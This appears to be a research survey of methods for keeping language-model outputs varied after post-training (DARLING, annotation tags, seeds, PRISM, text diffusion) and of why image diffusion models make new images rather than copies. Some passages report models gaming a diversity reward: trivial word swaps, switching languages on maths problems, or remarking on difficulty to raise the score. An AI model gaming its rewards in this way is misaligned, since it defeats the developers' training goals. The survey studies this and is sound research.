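Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts and compared DARLING with GRPO, which used the quality reward alone. AlpacaEval tests how well models follow instructions in general, with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length. EQ-Bench tests creative writing, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. NoveltyBench counts how many of a model's answers to a prompt, normally out of ten, are meaningfully different.

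| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | EQ-Bench rating | Different answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING mostly prevented the smaller model from losing variety, and it raised the larger model's variety well above the starting level. It also beat two other methods on all three measures: the unlikeliness reward, which favours rare answers, and DivPO, which was tested only on the smaller model.

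Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from a change other than its diversity reward: it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division can amplify noise when reward scores are close together. When Li and colleagues removed this step from GRPO too, GRPO's AlpacaEval win rate with the smaller model rose to 52.6%, and it nearly matched DARLING on another creative writing test, at 68.1% against 68.8%. DARLING's outputs were still much more varied, with 5.49 different answers against 2.28 for GRPO.

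*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also combines quality with difference in meaning, but bases diversity on the determinant of a table of similarities between answers. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5 and zero for identical answers. In a larger group, one identical pair makes the determinant zero. DARLING's measure penalises repetition less. If eight answers consist of two ideas repeated four times each, every answer differs from four of the other seven, so its diversity is 4/7, or about 0.57.

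### Judges that prefer the familiar

All these methods depend on the judge of quality. If reward models have learned the human preference for familiar text, they may give original stories lower scores. In the storm example, a one-point penalty would lower B's score to 6.5, below the threshold of 6.9, and DivPO would then prefer the lighthouse story, as DPO does. The results would not show this penalty if the same reward model also scored the final stories, as ArmoRM did for the word lists.

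This fault is possible but not established in these judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini's small experiment found no clear sign that post-training makes model judges favour predictable stories. Li and colleagues reduced the risk by testing DARLING with different judges from the one they used in training. But the test judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also post-trained language models, so they could share some of the training judge's preferences. Creative Preference Optimization uses human ratings to choose the preferred answer, so that choice doesn't depend on a model's preferences, though it is still subject to human biases.

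### Gaming the measure of diversity

A model can also raise its diversity score without producing more ideas. A simple measure is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. The sentence "At dusk the keeper Elias climbs the lighthouse stairs alone" contains seven such sequences. Changing "Elias" to "Marcus" makes four of them new, and changing "lighthouse" to "windmill" as well brings the total to six. The score is then 86%, although the story has barely changed.

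Li and colleagues tried this measure in place of their classifier. On general prompts, quality was about the same as with DARLING, but the model gave only 3.59 different answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for DARLING. On maths problems, the model often gamed the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING. This is over-optimisation of a diversity reward, because the model raised its score through unwanted changes.

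The classifier is less likely to count small changes of wording as variety, but Li and colleagues trained it on the same human judgements that underlie NoveltyBench's own classifier. In those judgements, people marked two answers as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The training reward and the test therefore probably share many errors, so a high NoveltyBench score is not independent evidence of variety.

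An example in the paper suggests one such blind spot. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of explanation. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons. The new answers are more varied, but they include the reasoning the user asked to leave out.

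*Creative Priming*, a later independent test, found a similar change in style when it compared DARLING with other methods on NoveltyBench, using a version of Qwen3-8B as the reference. DARLING made answers longer, doubled the use of lists and changed the frequencies of common function words more than any other method tested. The paper concludes that much of DARLING's added deviation is a change of style rather than content. It does not estimate how much, so some of the gain may still come from new ideas.

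Length can distort the choice of training examples as well. *Diverse, not Short* therefore selects preference pairs for diversity and quality while keeping the answers similar in length. Training on only 3,000 pairs increased diversity in Llama-3.1-8B and two OLMo-2 models, with small losses or gains in quality.

Stories can also differ in names or wording but share the same structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examined the emotional arc of stories, or how their mood rises and falls, and the type of opening. Both still became less varied in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Earlier tests had mostly measured words or embeddings, which can miss this loss of variety.

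Human readers offer a better check, but the available studies mostly ask them about single stories. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a post-trained model to mark passages where it should write more like a base model. People rated this model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases. However, a model could win every such comparison by writing the same excellent story each time. To test variety, readers need to see several stories by each model. D K and Hatzel's comparison would be suitable because it shows whether a model's stories differ from one another as much as people's do, and readers could rate the same stories for quality.

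## Language models that choose an idea before the words

An ordinary language model draws one token at a time and has no separate step for deciding what a story will be about. The subject follows from whichever names and places come up early. Several research groups have tried to move this choice to the start by having the model write a short description of its answer first, giving it a random signal that steers the whole answer, or having it fill in the words of a text in any order.

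Choosing an idea before the words might help a model learn a varied distribution from less data, or keep more of that variety through post-training. It isn't necessary in principle, because next-word probabilities can represent any distribution over texts.

### Separating the subject from the wording

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, split a model's distribution over answers into two parts:

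P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z), summed over z.

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and z is a description of the answer's content, such as its topic, characters and setting. R is the distribution over descriptions, and Q is the distribution over texts that fit a given description.

Fine-tuning normally changes both Q and R. Developers want a new Q because a base model often writes rambling or irrelevant answers. They may not want a new R, because the fine-tuning data usually cover far fewer subjects than the pre-training data. Suppose a base model's stories are divided equally among shipwrecks, lawsuits, harvests and haunted houses, while the stories in the fine-tuning data are 85% about haunted houses and 5% about each of the other subjects. A model that matches the fine-tuning data has an effective number of 1.4 subjects instead of 4. Combining the old R with the new Q would give well-written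 stories still divided equally among the four subjects.

Annotation-anchored training aims for this combination in three steps:

1. Before pre-training, another language model adds a few tags to each passage of the training text. For a passage in which a Mrs. Sinclair leaves for the city, the tags include the topic "family relationships" and the action "departure". The new model trains on the tags and the text together, so it learns to predict what the next passage will be about, then the passage itself.
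2. For fine-tuning, the same annotator adds tags to each example answer. The model sees these tags, but the loss leaves them out. Training therefore teaches the model how to write an answer that fits the tags, but not which tags to choose.
3. When someone uses the model, it samples tags first and then writes an answer to fit them. The software removes the tags.

Leaving the tags out of the loss removes the direct pressure on them, but the fine-tuned model's descriptions can still drift because the same weights produce both the tags and the answers.

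### Larger models and larger losses

To measure variety, Springer and colleagues asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name. The diversity score is the average entropy of these labels.

They first tested released models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm ideas first, or to write up to 32 stories in one reply, did not make their stories as varied as the base models' stories. This suggests that choosing an idea first doesn't help much if post-training has narrowed the range of ideas.

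Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely, including its lack of variety. In their own models, a better fit to these data did go with less varied stories, and so did training on more examples. They trained these models from scratch, with the following diversity scores:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
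|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pre-training | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base model, pre-training with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored training, no tags before the answer | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

For the largest model, standard fine-tuning lowered the score by 1.68, and annotation-anchored training recovered about 85% of that drop, compared with about 73% for the smallest model and 56% for the middle one. The drop from standard fine-tuning was largest for the middle model, so it didn't grow steadily with model size.

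The last row shows that the extra variety comes from the tags. When the same models answered without writing tags first, their stories were about as repetitive as those of models with standard fine-tuning. Including tags in pre-training also mattered, since a model with 1 billion parameters that was first trained on them in fine-tuning scored only 7.06.

In a separate experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The variety of topics in the output followed the variety in the data with standard fine-tuning, but depended on it much less with annotation-anchored training.

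### Quality and cost

Variety increased with little overall change in scores on standard tests. On the GSM8K maths problems, the model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 36.4% with annotation-anchored training and 35.4% with standard fine-tuning. Its average over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3%, compared with 62.4%. However, the annotated model's average was raised by BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 8.3 points higher. It did worse on seven of the other eight tests, and without BoolQ its average was 61.8%, compared with 63.1%. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the tags took up part of a fixed training budget, so the annotated model saw less ordinary text.

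The evidence on story quality is weaker. At the same quality score, annotation-anchored models wrote more varied stories than standard ones, but the scores came from the same Qwen model that wrote the tags and measured the diversity. When GPT-5.4 measured diversity instead, the annotation-anchored model was still ahead, but its lead at a temperature of 1 fell from 1.4 to 0.7. No people rated the stories. One of the published examples has an unusual but not very coherent opening about a soaring crime rate and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

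Producing the tags also takes a lot of compute. Annotating the pre-training text of about 60 billion tokens took roughly three days on a machine with eight H100 chips, while pre-training the largest model on the same machine took two days. At that rate, annotating a collection of 6 trillion tokens, like the one used for Olmo 3, would take about 300 days. Annotation would be a smaller share of the total compute for a large model, because only the training compute rises with model size. Developers can also reuse the tags. But adding the method to an existing model would take a lot of compute, because the method needs tags from the start of training.

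### A toy task that requires planning

Nobody can easily check whether a story already appears in a model's training data. *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, by Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, therefore uses small invented tasks in which a program can check whether an output is new. The researchers took inspiration from jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it links the shoes to the spies.

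In the simplest task, called sibling discovery, there are five parents with 500 children each. The model must produce two children followed by the parent they share. It never sees a list of families and must work them out from examples. The score is

(number of distinct outputs that are valid and absent from the training data) / (number of outputs).

Suppose a model produces ten outputs. Two are invalid because they pair children from different families, and three repeat training examples. The other five are valid and new, but two are identical. That leaves four distinct outputs, so the score is 0.4. A perfect sampler would score above 0.9, because the 50,000 training examples cover only a small part of the possible pairs within families.

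The easiest way to solve the task is to pick a parent, then two of its children. A model that does this needs to learn only 5 × 500 = 2,500 parent-child links, each of which appears about 40 times in the training data.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-word training discourages this solution. During training, the model sees the two correct children before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up the parent they share and never has to learn to choose one in advance. It must then learn to predict the second child directly from the first, but the training data contain at most 4% of the about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings. With m parents and n children each, choosing the parent first takes on the order of m·n examples to learn, while predicting one child from the other takes on the order of m·n².

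This argument is about how much data a model needs. It doesn't prove that next-word training must fail, because a model could still learn to go from the first child to its parent and then to another child. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to shrink as the amount of training data grows.

Their other three tasks are harder to plan. In one, the model has learned a network of 999 points and must name three that are all connected to one another. In the other two, it must list, in scrambled order, connections that can be rearranged into a circle or a line. In these two tasks, a list doesn't count as new if only the names of the points have changed, just as renaming a story's characters doesn't give it a new plot.

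### Predicting several tokens at once

One remedy is multi-token training, in which the model must predict every token of the answer from the prompt alone, with filler in place of the earlier correct tokens. The model can no longer look up the parent from the two children, so it must learn how the whole answer fits together. Nagarajan and colleagues combined the multi-token loss with the ordinary next-token loss, and the trained model still generated its answers one token at a time.

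Multi-token training raised the score of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on the sibling and network tasks. It gave little or no benefit to a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters. A text diffusion model of that size scored up to five times as high as next-word training.

The gains came largely from less copying of the training data. In one comparison on the sibling task, the small model with multi-token training produced fewer distinct valid outputs than the one with next-word training, but fewer of them repeated the training data.

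Planning explains only part of the advantage of multi-token training. Putting the parent before the children lets a next-word model choose the parent first. This improved the model's score, but it still scored far below a model with multi-token training on the original order.

The results on ordinary text are much weaker. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and compared the variety of five summaries at equal quality, with quality measured by overlap with a reference summary. On the XSum articles, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied and had no effect on the smaller models'. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, only the two middle-sized models improved. Summaries leave little room for invention, so this isn't a strong test of the method.

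### Random seeds in the prompt

Seed-conditioning, tested in the same work, is another way to make the random choice early. In training, each example begins with a seed, a meaningless string such as ten random capital letters. To get a new output, the user supplies a new seed. The model then takes the most likely token at every step, so all the randomness comes from the seed.

On the toy tasks, seeds gave varied, original outputs even without random sampling of tokens, and often scored at least as well as temperature sampling. Without seeds, Gemma scored almost zero even with temperature sampling, because it kept producing the same outputs.

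Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why seeding with meaningless strings helps. They suggest that a seed lets the model work out one idea at a time, whereas temperature sampling requires it to combine the next tokens of many possible ideas into one set of probabilities. For the small GPT-2 model, part of the explanation is that its software allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. This excluded many valid outputs, but a new seed could change which 50 tokens were allowed. The small model's gain on the sibling and network tasks depended on this limit. Seeds had no effect on the variety of news summaries.

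### PRISM

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to full-length stories. It changed the training data as well as adding a random signal. Eight other models wrote many stories for each training prompt, and software grouped the stories by meaning and selected ones from different groups. The model therefore learned that one prompt can have several quite different good answers.

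The random signal is a set of small random numbers added to the embeddings of special tokens in the prompt, such as those that mark where a message begins. The software draws new numbers for each training step and each answer. Xu and colleagues intend the model to use this noise to choose one of the possible answers.

Two models each generated 30 stories for each of 100 prompts. Diversity is the average embedding distance between stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored quality out of 100. The table shows the results for WritingPrompts.

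| Method | Qwen 7B: diversity | Qwen 7B: quality | Llama 8B: diversity | Llama 8B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| GEM | 42.3 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 46.1 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| PRISM with randomly chosen answers | 36.8 | 42.2 | 35.7 | 45.9 |

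PRISM had the best quality for both models and nearly the best diversity. But varied training answers alone produced almost 90% of its diversity gain over standard fine-tuning. Adding noise to them mainly improved quality, which is strange if the noise is meant to select between equally good answers.

Another problem with the theory is that a model minimises its training loss by ignoring the noise, which is independent of the training answer and so can't help predict it. Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers. A model that ignores the noise gives each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the noise to give one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1 will give the wrong answer the higher probability half the time, for an average loss of 1.20. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach the optimum without using the noise, and attribute the effect they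 observed to training that stops before the optimum. In seed-conditioning, by contrast, each training example has its own seed, so the seed carries information about the answer.

A more direct test would generate many stories from the same noise and check whether they share a plot more often than stories generated from different noise.

In maths and programming, PRISM's advantage was mostly small. With 64 attempts per problem, a Llama model using PRISM solved 79.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 76.6% after standard fine-tuning and 78.2% with NEFTune, an older method that adds noise only during training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, PRISM solved seven, NEFTune six and standard fine-tuning three.

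### Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model doesn't have to write from left to right. In the most common kind, every position starts blank. The model predicts a token for each blank, the software keeps one or more of the predictions, and the process repeats until the text is complete. The model could therefore generate the end of a story before the beginning. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) points out that the denoising steps are another source of randomness besides token sampling.

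In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained a diffusion model and a next-word model on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, then generated 1,000 texts with each. Only 3.3% of the next-word model's texts had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's. But the models hardly differed on other measures. For example, Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, was 0.341 for the next-word model and 0.334 for the diffusion model.

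Comparing openings probably exaggerates the difference in variety. Nearly all of the next-word model's texts began with "Once", as stories of this kind often do. The diffusion model's published examples begin in the middle of a scene, which may be why their openings are unusual. One reaches "Once upon a time" only after two lines of dialogue. The diffusion model's texts also contained more grammatical errors, and the two models used different sampling settings, so the comparison isn't at equal quality. The models were small, and Vicentino trained each only once.

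A fair comparison also needs better measures than the usual ones. Researchers often judge text diffusion models by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable their output is to another language model, and by how varied the words are within each text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, replaced 512 passages of real web text with copies of a single passage. Both scores improved, with perplexity falling from 15.1 to 6.4 and word variety within each text rising slightly. A model could therefore appear to match another in quality and diversity while producing the same text every time.

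### Does writing in any order help?

Maths and programming problems allow a clearer test, because a program can check the answers. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same diffusion models both with a flexible order for filling in blanks and with a fixed left-to-right order. With a single attempt at each problem, the flexible order was often as good or better, but with many attempts, the models solved more problems from left to right. Given 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval programming problem, a model called LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only when it wrote from left to right, and 0.6% only when it used the flexible order.

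Ni and colleagues blame the flexible order. The models filled in easy tokens first and postponed uncertain ones, such as "Therefore" or "Since", which often determine where an argument goes next. By the time a model returned to these words, the surrounding text left few options for what they could be.

*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a different cause. In the standard procedure, the software draws a token for every blank but keeps only the one the model gave the highest probability. This filters out nearly all of the less likely tokens. Suppose there are 128 blanks, and at each of them the most likely token has a probability of 10% and 19 others share the remaining 90%. A less likely token is kept only if none of the 128 draws produces the most likely token for its blank. The chance of that is 0.9^128, or about one in 720,000, although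 ordinary sampling would choose a less likely token nine times out of ten.

Their alternative chooses the blank where the model is most confident, draws a single token for it and keeps the result. At a temperature of 1.2, about 37% of the tokens LLaDA kept were not its most probable choice, compared with about 1% under the standard procedure. The number of problems solved when the model had many attempts rose to about the same level as with left-to-right writing. Since this method also postpones uncertain words, postponing them can't be the main reason for the loss of variety.

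Jeon and colleagues then had the model fill the most uncertain blank first and continue as before. On HumanEval, LLaDA solved 69.7% of initially failed problems within 64 attempts this way, compared with 54.5% when writing left to right. On GSM8K, the share rose only from 93.0% to 94.0%. They also raised the temperature for the first token, but doing the same for left-to-right writing helped much less. Making one uncertain choice early can therefore help a model find more solutions.

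These experiments compare ways of running the same diffusion models, so they don't show whether diffusion models produce more varied text than next-word models of equal quality. The two kinds of model may also be more alike than they seem. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA writes mostly from left to right even when any order is allowed, with reversals of only one or two tokens, while Dream, another diffusion model, uses a more flexible order.

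## Why diffusion models make new images instead of copies

A diffusion model that fully achieved its training objective would only reproduce its training images. New images come from networks that fall short of this objective. One explanation for the shortfall is the networks' architecture, and another is that developers stop training before copying begins.

### The best denoiser only makes copies

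In training, the software adds random noise of a known strength to an image, and the network estimates the original. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little towards the network's estimate while lowering the noise level.

A noisy image could have come from several originals. Squared error is lowest when the network outputs their average, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source, and *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) notes that this is the only minimum. With a finite training set, the possible originals are the training images. For a noisy image x and noise level s, the weight of training image xᵢ is proportional to

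exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2s²).

The best denoiser therefore outputs a weighted average of training images. At high noise levels the weights are similar and the average is a blur, while at low noise levels the closest training image gets almost all the weight.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example in which the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1. After common factors cancel, their weights are proportional to e^(−x/s²) and e^(x/s²), so the best estimate is

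D(x) = (e^(x/s²) − e^(−x/s²)) / (e^(x/s²) + e^(−x/s²)) = tanh(x/s²).

For a noisy value of 0.2, the estimate is 0.20 at s = 1, 0.66 at s = 0.5 and 0.9999 at s = 0.2.

In a simple sampling method without extra randomness, each 1% cut in the noise level moves the sample 1% of the way towards the estimate. Here are the paths of two samples, one of which starts almost exactly in the middle:

| Noise level s | First sample | Second sample |
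|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If a diffusion model is trained on only two numbers, −1 and +1, and learns to remove noise ideally for that training set, samples that start above zero end at +1 and samples that start below zero end at −1. The model never produces a new number, such as 0.5. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the same two-point case, in which samples become trapped near one of the points once the noise falls below a critical level. If the same kind of model were trained on 50,000 images, every sample would likewise end at one of those images.

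A diffusion model that fully minimised its training loss would copy its training images, because the training set is finite. With unlimited images, the same objective would lead to the true distribution of images, including ones that nobody has collected. Copying is therefore a form of over-optimisation. The same could happen with cross-entropy in principle, since a language model with the lowest possible loss on a finite collection of texts would only reproduce those texts.

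### Patches from different images

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) attributes the novelty of generated images to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network calculates each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of input pixels. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network uses the same weights at every position. Researchers had long regarded both properties merely as limitations, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

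Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that has both properties. For each pixel, their formula has four steps:

1. Take the patch of the noisy image around the pixel.
2. Compare it with every patch of the same size in the training images, at every position.
3. Give each training patch a weight that depends on how closely it matches, using the same kind of exponential as above.
4. Estimate the clean pixel as the weighted average of the central pixels of the training patches.

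The weights still concentrate on one source as the noise falls, but each pixel now has its own weights, so distant parts of an image can come from different training images. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. Locality allows this mixing, since equivariance alone would produce only shifted copies of training images. Without equivariance, though, a patch from the top left of a training image could only appear at the top left of a new one.

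"An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models" proves that, when a model computes each pixel from only the patch around it, every pixel of a finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Suppose the training set contains one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. A model that minimised the training loss exactly could produce only those two images. The local model can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide qualify, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one. Such stripes alone give about 4.9 million different images of 32 by 32 pixels if the left and right edges are treated as joined.

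### How well the formula predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula by giving it the same starting noise as trained networks and comparing the resulting images pixel by pixel. They fitted only the patch size to the networks. The networks depended on large areas of the image early in generation and on small ones later. The table shows the median r² for two kinds of convolutional network, where 1 is a perfect match.

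| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best model on each dataset. The UNet result for faces uses the version of the formula without equivariance. This UNet can use the whole image to locate each pixel, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths nearly always appear in the same places.

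Many image generators also have attention layers, which let every part of an image influence every other part. For a UNet with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² between the local formula's predictions and the network's images fell to 0.77. The exact optimum, which only copies training images, scored 0.48 on the same images. Even a wrong theory can therefore get a fairly high r², probably because the predicted and generated images start from the same noise. The local formula still left less than half as much error as the exact optimum. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to turn the formula's patch mosaic into a coherent object, often by separating it from a smoother background.

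Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found a closer match with attention early in training. They trained UNets with attention and diffusion transformers, which rely on attention throughout, on 10,000 images from each dataset. They also chose the patch size by how well the formula removed noise from held-out images, without fitting it to the networks, which makes the test stricter. These are the median r² values after 30 and 400 passes through the data:

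| Training images | Transformer, 30 passes | Transformer, 400 passes | UNet, 30 passes | UNet, 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Early in training, two networks trained on sets with no images in common produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Neither could have copied from the other's training set, so both must have learned something general about the images.

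Hunt and colleagues also worked out how large a patch can be before the formula starts to copy. They prove that, for large datasets, the formula copies when a noisy patch carries more information than it takes to single out one training image, and makes new images when the patch carries less. Singling out one of 10,000 images takes about 13 bits, and each doubling of the dataset adds one bit. Patches carry more information as the noise falls, so they have to shrink during generation to avoid copying. In one test at a fixed noise level, patches 7 pixels wide worked best on an unseen image. With patches 15 pixels wide, the formula restored a training image perfectly but did badly on the unseen one.

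### Locality is not the only cause

*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) argues that locality alone cannot explain why diffusion models succeed. Levine and Weiss trained versions of a UNet on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and compared the images each version generated from the same starting noise.

| Version | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Standard UNet | New, fairly realistic faces |
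| One more pooling layer | Mostly copies |
| One fewer pooling layer | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding, which joins opposite edges | Faces that ignore position |

Much of this fits the locality account. Pooling layers increase the area that each pixel depends on, so adding one should make copying easier. Kamb and Ganguli's theory also covers padding, since joining the edges removes the network's information about position. The version with fewer channels is better evidence for the objection, because each pixel depends on the same area as in the standard UNet but this version's images are blurred.

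Levine and Weiss also tested simple networks in which every pixel can depend on the whole image. A network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units copied its training images, while versions with 500 and 100 units made new but less detailed ones. Limited capacity can therefore prevent copying even when the network isn't restricted to local information. But they compared outputs mostly by looking at sample images and trained on only 1,000 faces, so the results don't show how much capacity and locality each matter in a large image generator.

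### Good images first, copies later

A network that can copy its training images may need a very long time to learn to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured this delay in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained UNets on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale face images from CelebA and generated 10,000 images at various points in training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

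With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. This rule implies the following windows for stopping:

| Training images | Good images from | Copies from |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100,000 steps | 150,000 steps |
| 2,048 | 100,000 steps | 610,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
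| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

With fewer than about 330 images, there would be no window. For the largest set, the rule may predict copying too early, because the loss on unseen images was still close to the loss on training images after 11 million steps.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the best denoiser. At low noise levels, its output jumps between training images. In the two-number example at s = 0.1, the estimate rises from −0.76 to +0.76 as x rises from −0.01 to +0.01. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and sharp changes much later. The smooth part of the denoiser is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the jumps depend on the particular images in the training set. In a simplified network that could be analysed mathematically, the two parts had separate learning times, and only the time needed to learn the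 jumps grew with the size of the dataset.

Doubling a network's width roughly halved both the training time it needed to make good images and the time before it began copying training images, so the window between the two opened at about the same dataset size. This held for networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters. A network with enough training data for its size should be unable to copy the whole training set, however long it trains.

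Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested these predictions on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, with networks of up to 201 million parameters. Again, the time before copying began grew in proportion to dataset size. Larger networks began to copy sooner but produced better images before that point.

The two studies disagree about the role of repetition. Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying began, so copying began after a roughly fixed number of passes through the data. Bonnaire and colleagues used every image in each step and found that larger datasets still took more steps, and therefore more passes, before copying began. Marion and Wu used batches of only 16 to 128 images, so both results may be correct for the batch sizes tested.

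### When to stop training

These results support stopping early, but they don't give a number of steps that applies to other models. Bonnaire and colleagues mostly trained with SGD, and in their tests on artificial data, Adam needed far fewer steps to reach both points.

The loss on images kept out of training is a better guide. In the CelebA experiments, it began to rise above the training loss some time before copies appeared.

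The usual quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), does not detect copying. It compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so a set of perfect copies can score very well. Marion and Wu found almost no difference between FID measured against training images and against unseen ones, even as the model went from making new images to making copies. On CIFAR-10, the score also improved, got worse and then improved again, for reasons they could not identify. A late improvement in FID is therefore not evidence that the model is making better new images.

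Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large models seldom copy because their datasets are so big that copying would take longer than any reasonable training run. They think the more important question is what a model learns before that point. The local formula partly answers this, but it matches networks less well after 400 passes than after 30, which suggests that they gradually move away from it.

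### Recombination and its failures

A patch mosaic is new as a whole, but its parts come from the training data, so a model's output can be far more varied than its training set without containing any new kind of part. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) extends the idea from patches to features such as style and content, which would let a model combine a known style with a subject that never appeared in that style in the data. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the local account to discrete data such as text, and argues that novelty is not a failure to learn the data. That claim is compatible with Kamb and Ganguli's view, because a network can fail to match its training set exactly while coming closer to the true distribution.

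Recombination also explains some well-known mistakes. Kamb and Ganguli's clothing models produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with more than one toe, and the formula made the same mistakes when given the same noise. Late in generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about 5 pixels wide, so one part of the image can become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere. Extra fingers in larger models may have the same cause, but Kamb and Ganguli did not test this.

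Avoiding such mistakes requires information from the whole image at the right time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, looked for that time in two large models, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They restricted attention so that each part of an image could draw directly only on nearby parts, then compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. The restriction made little difference during most of generation but a large one during a limited period, when the class label or text prompt also had its greatest effect on the predictions.

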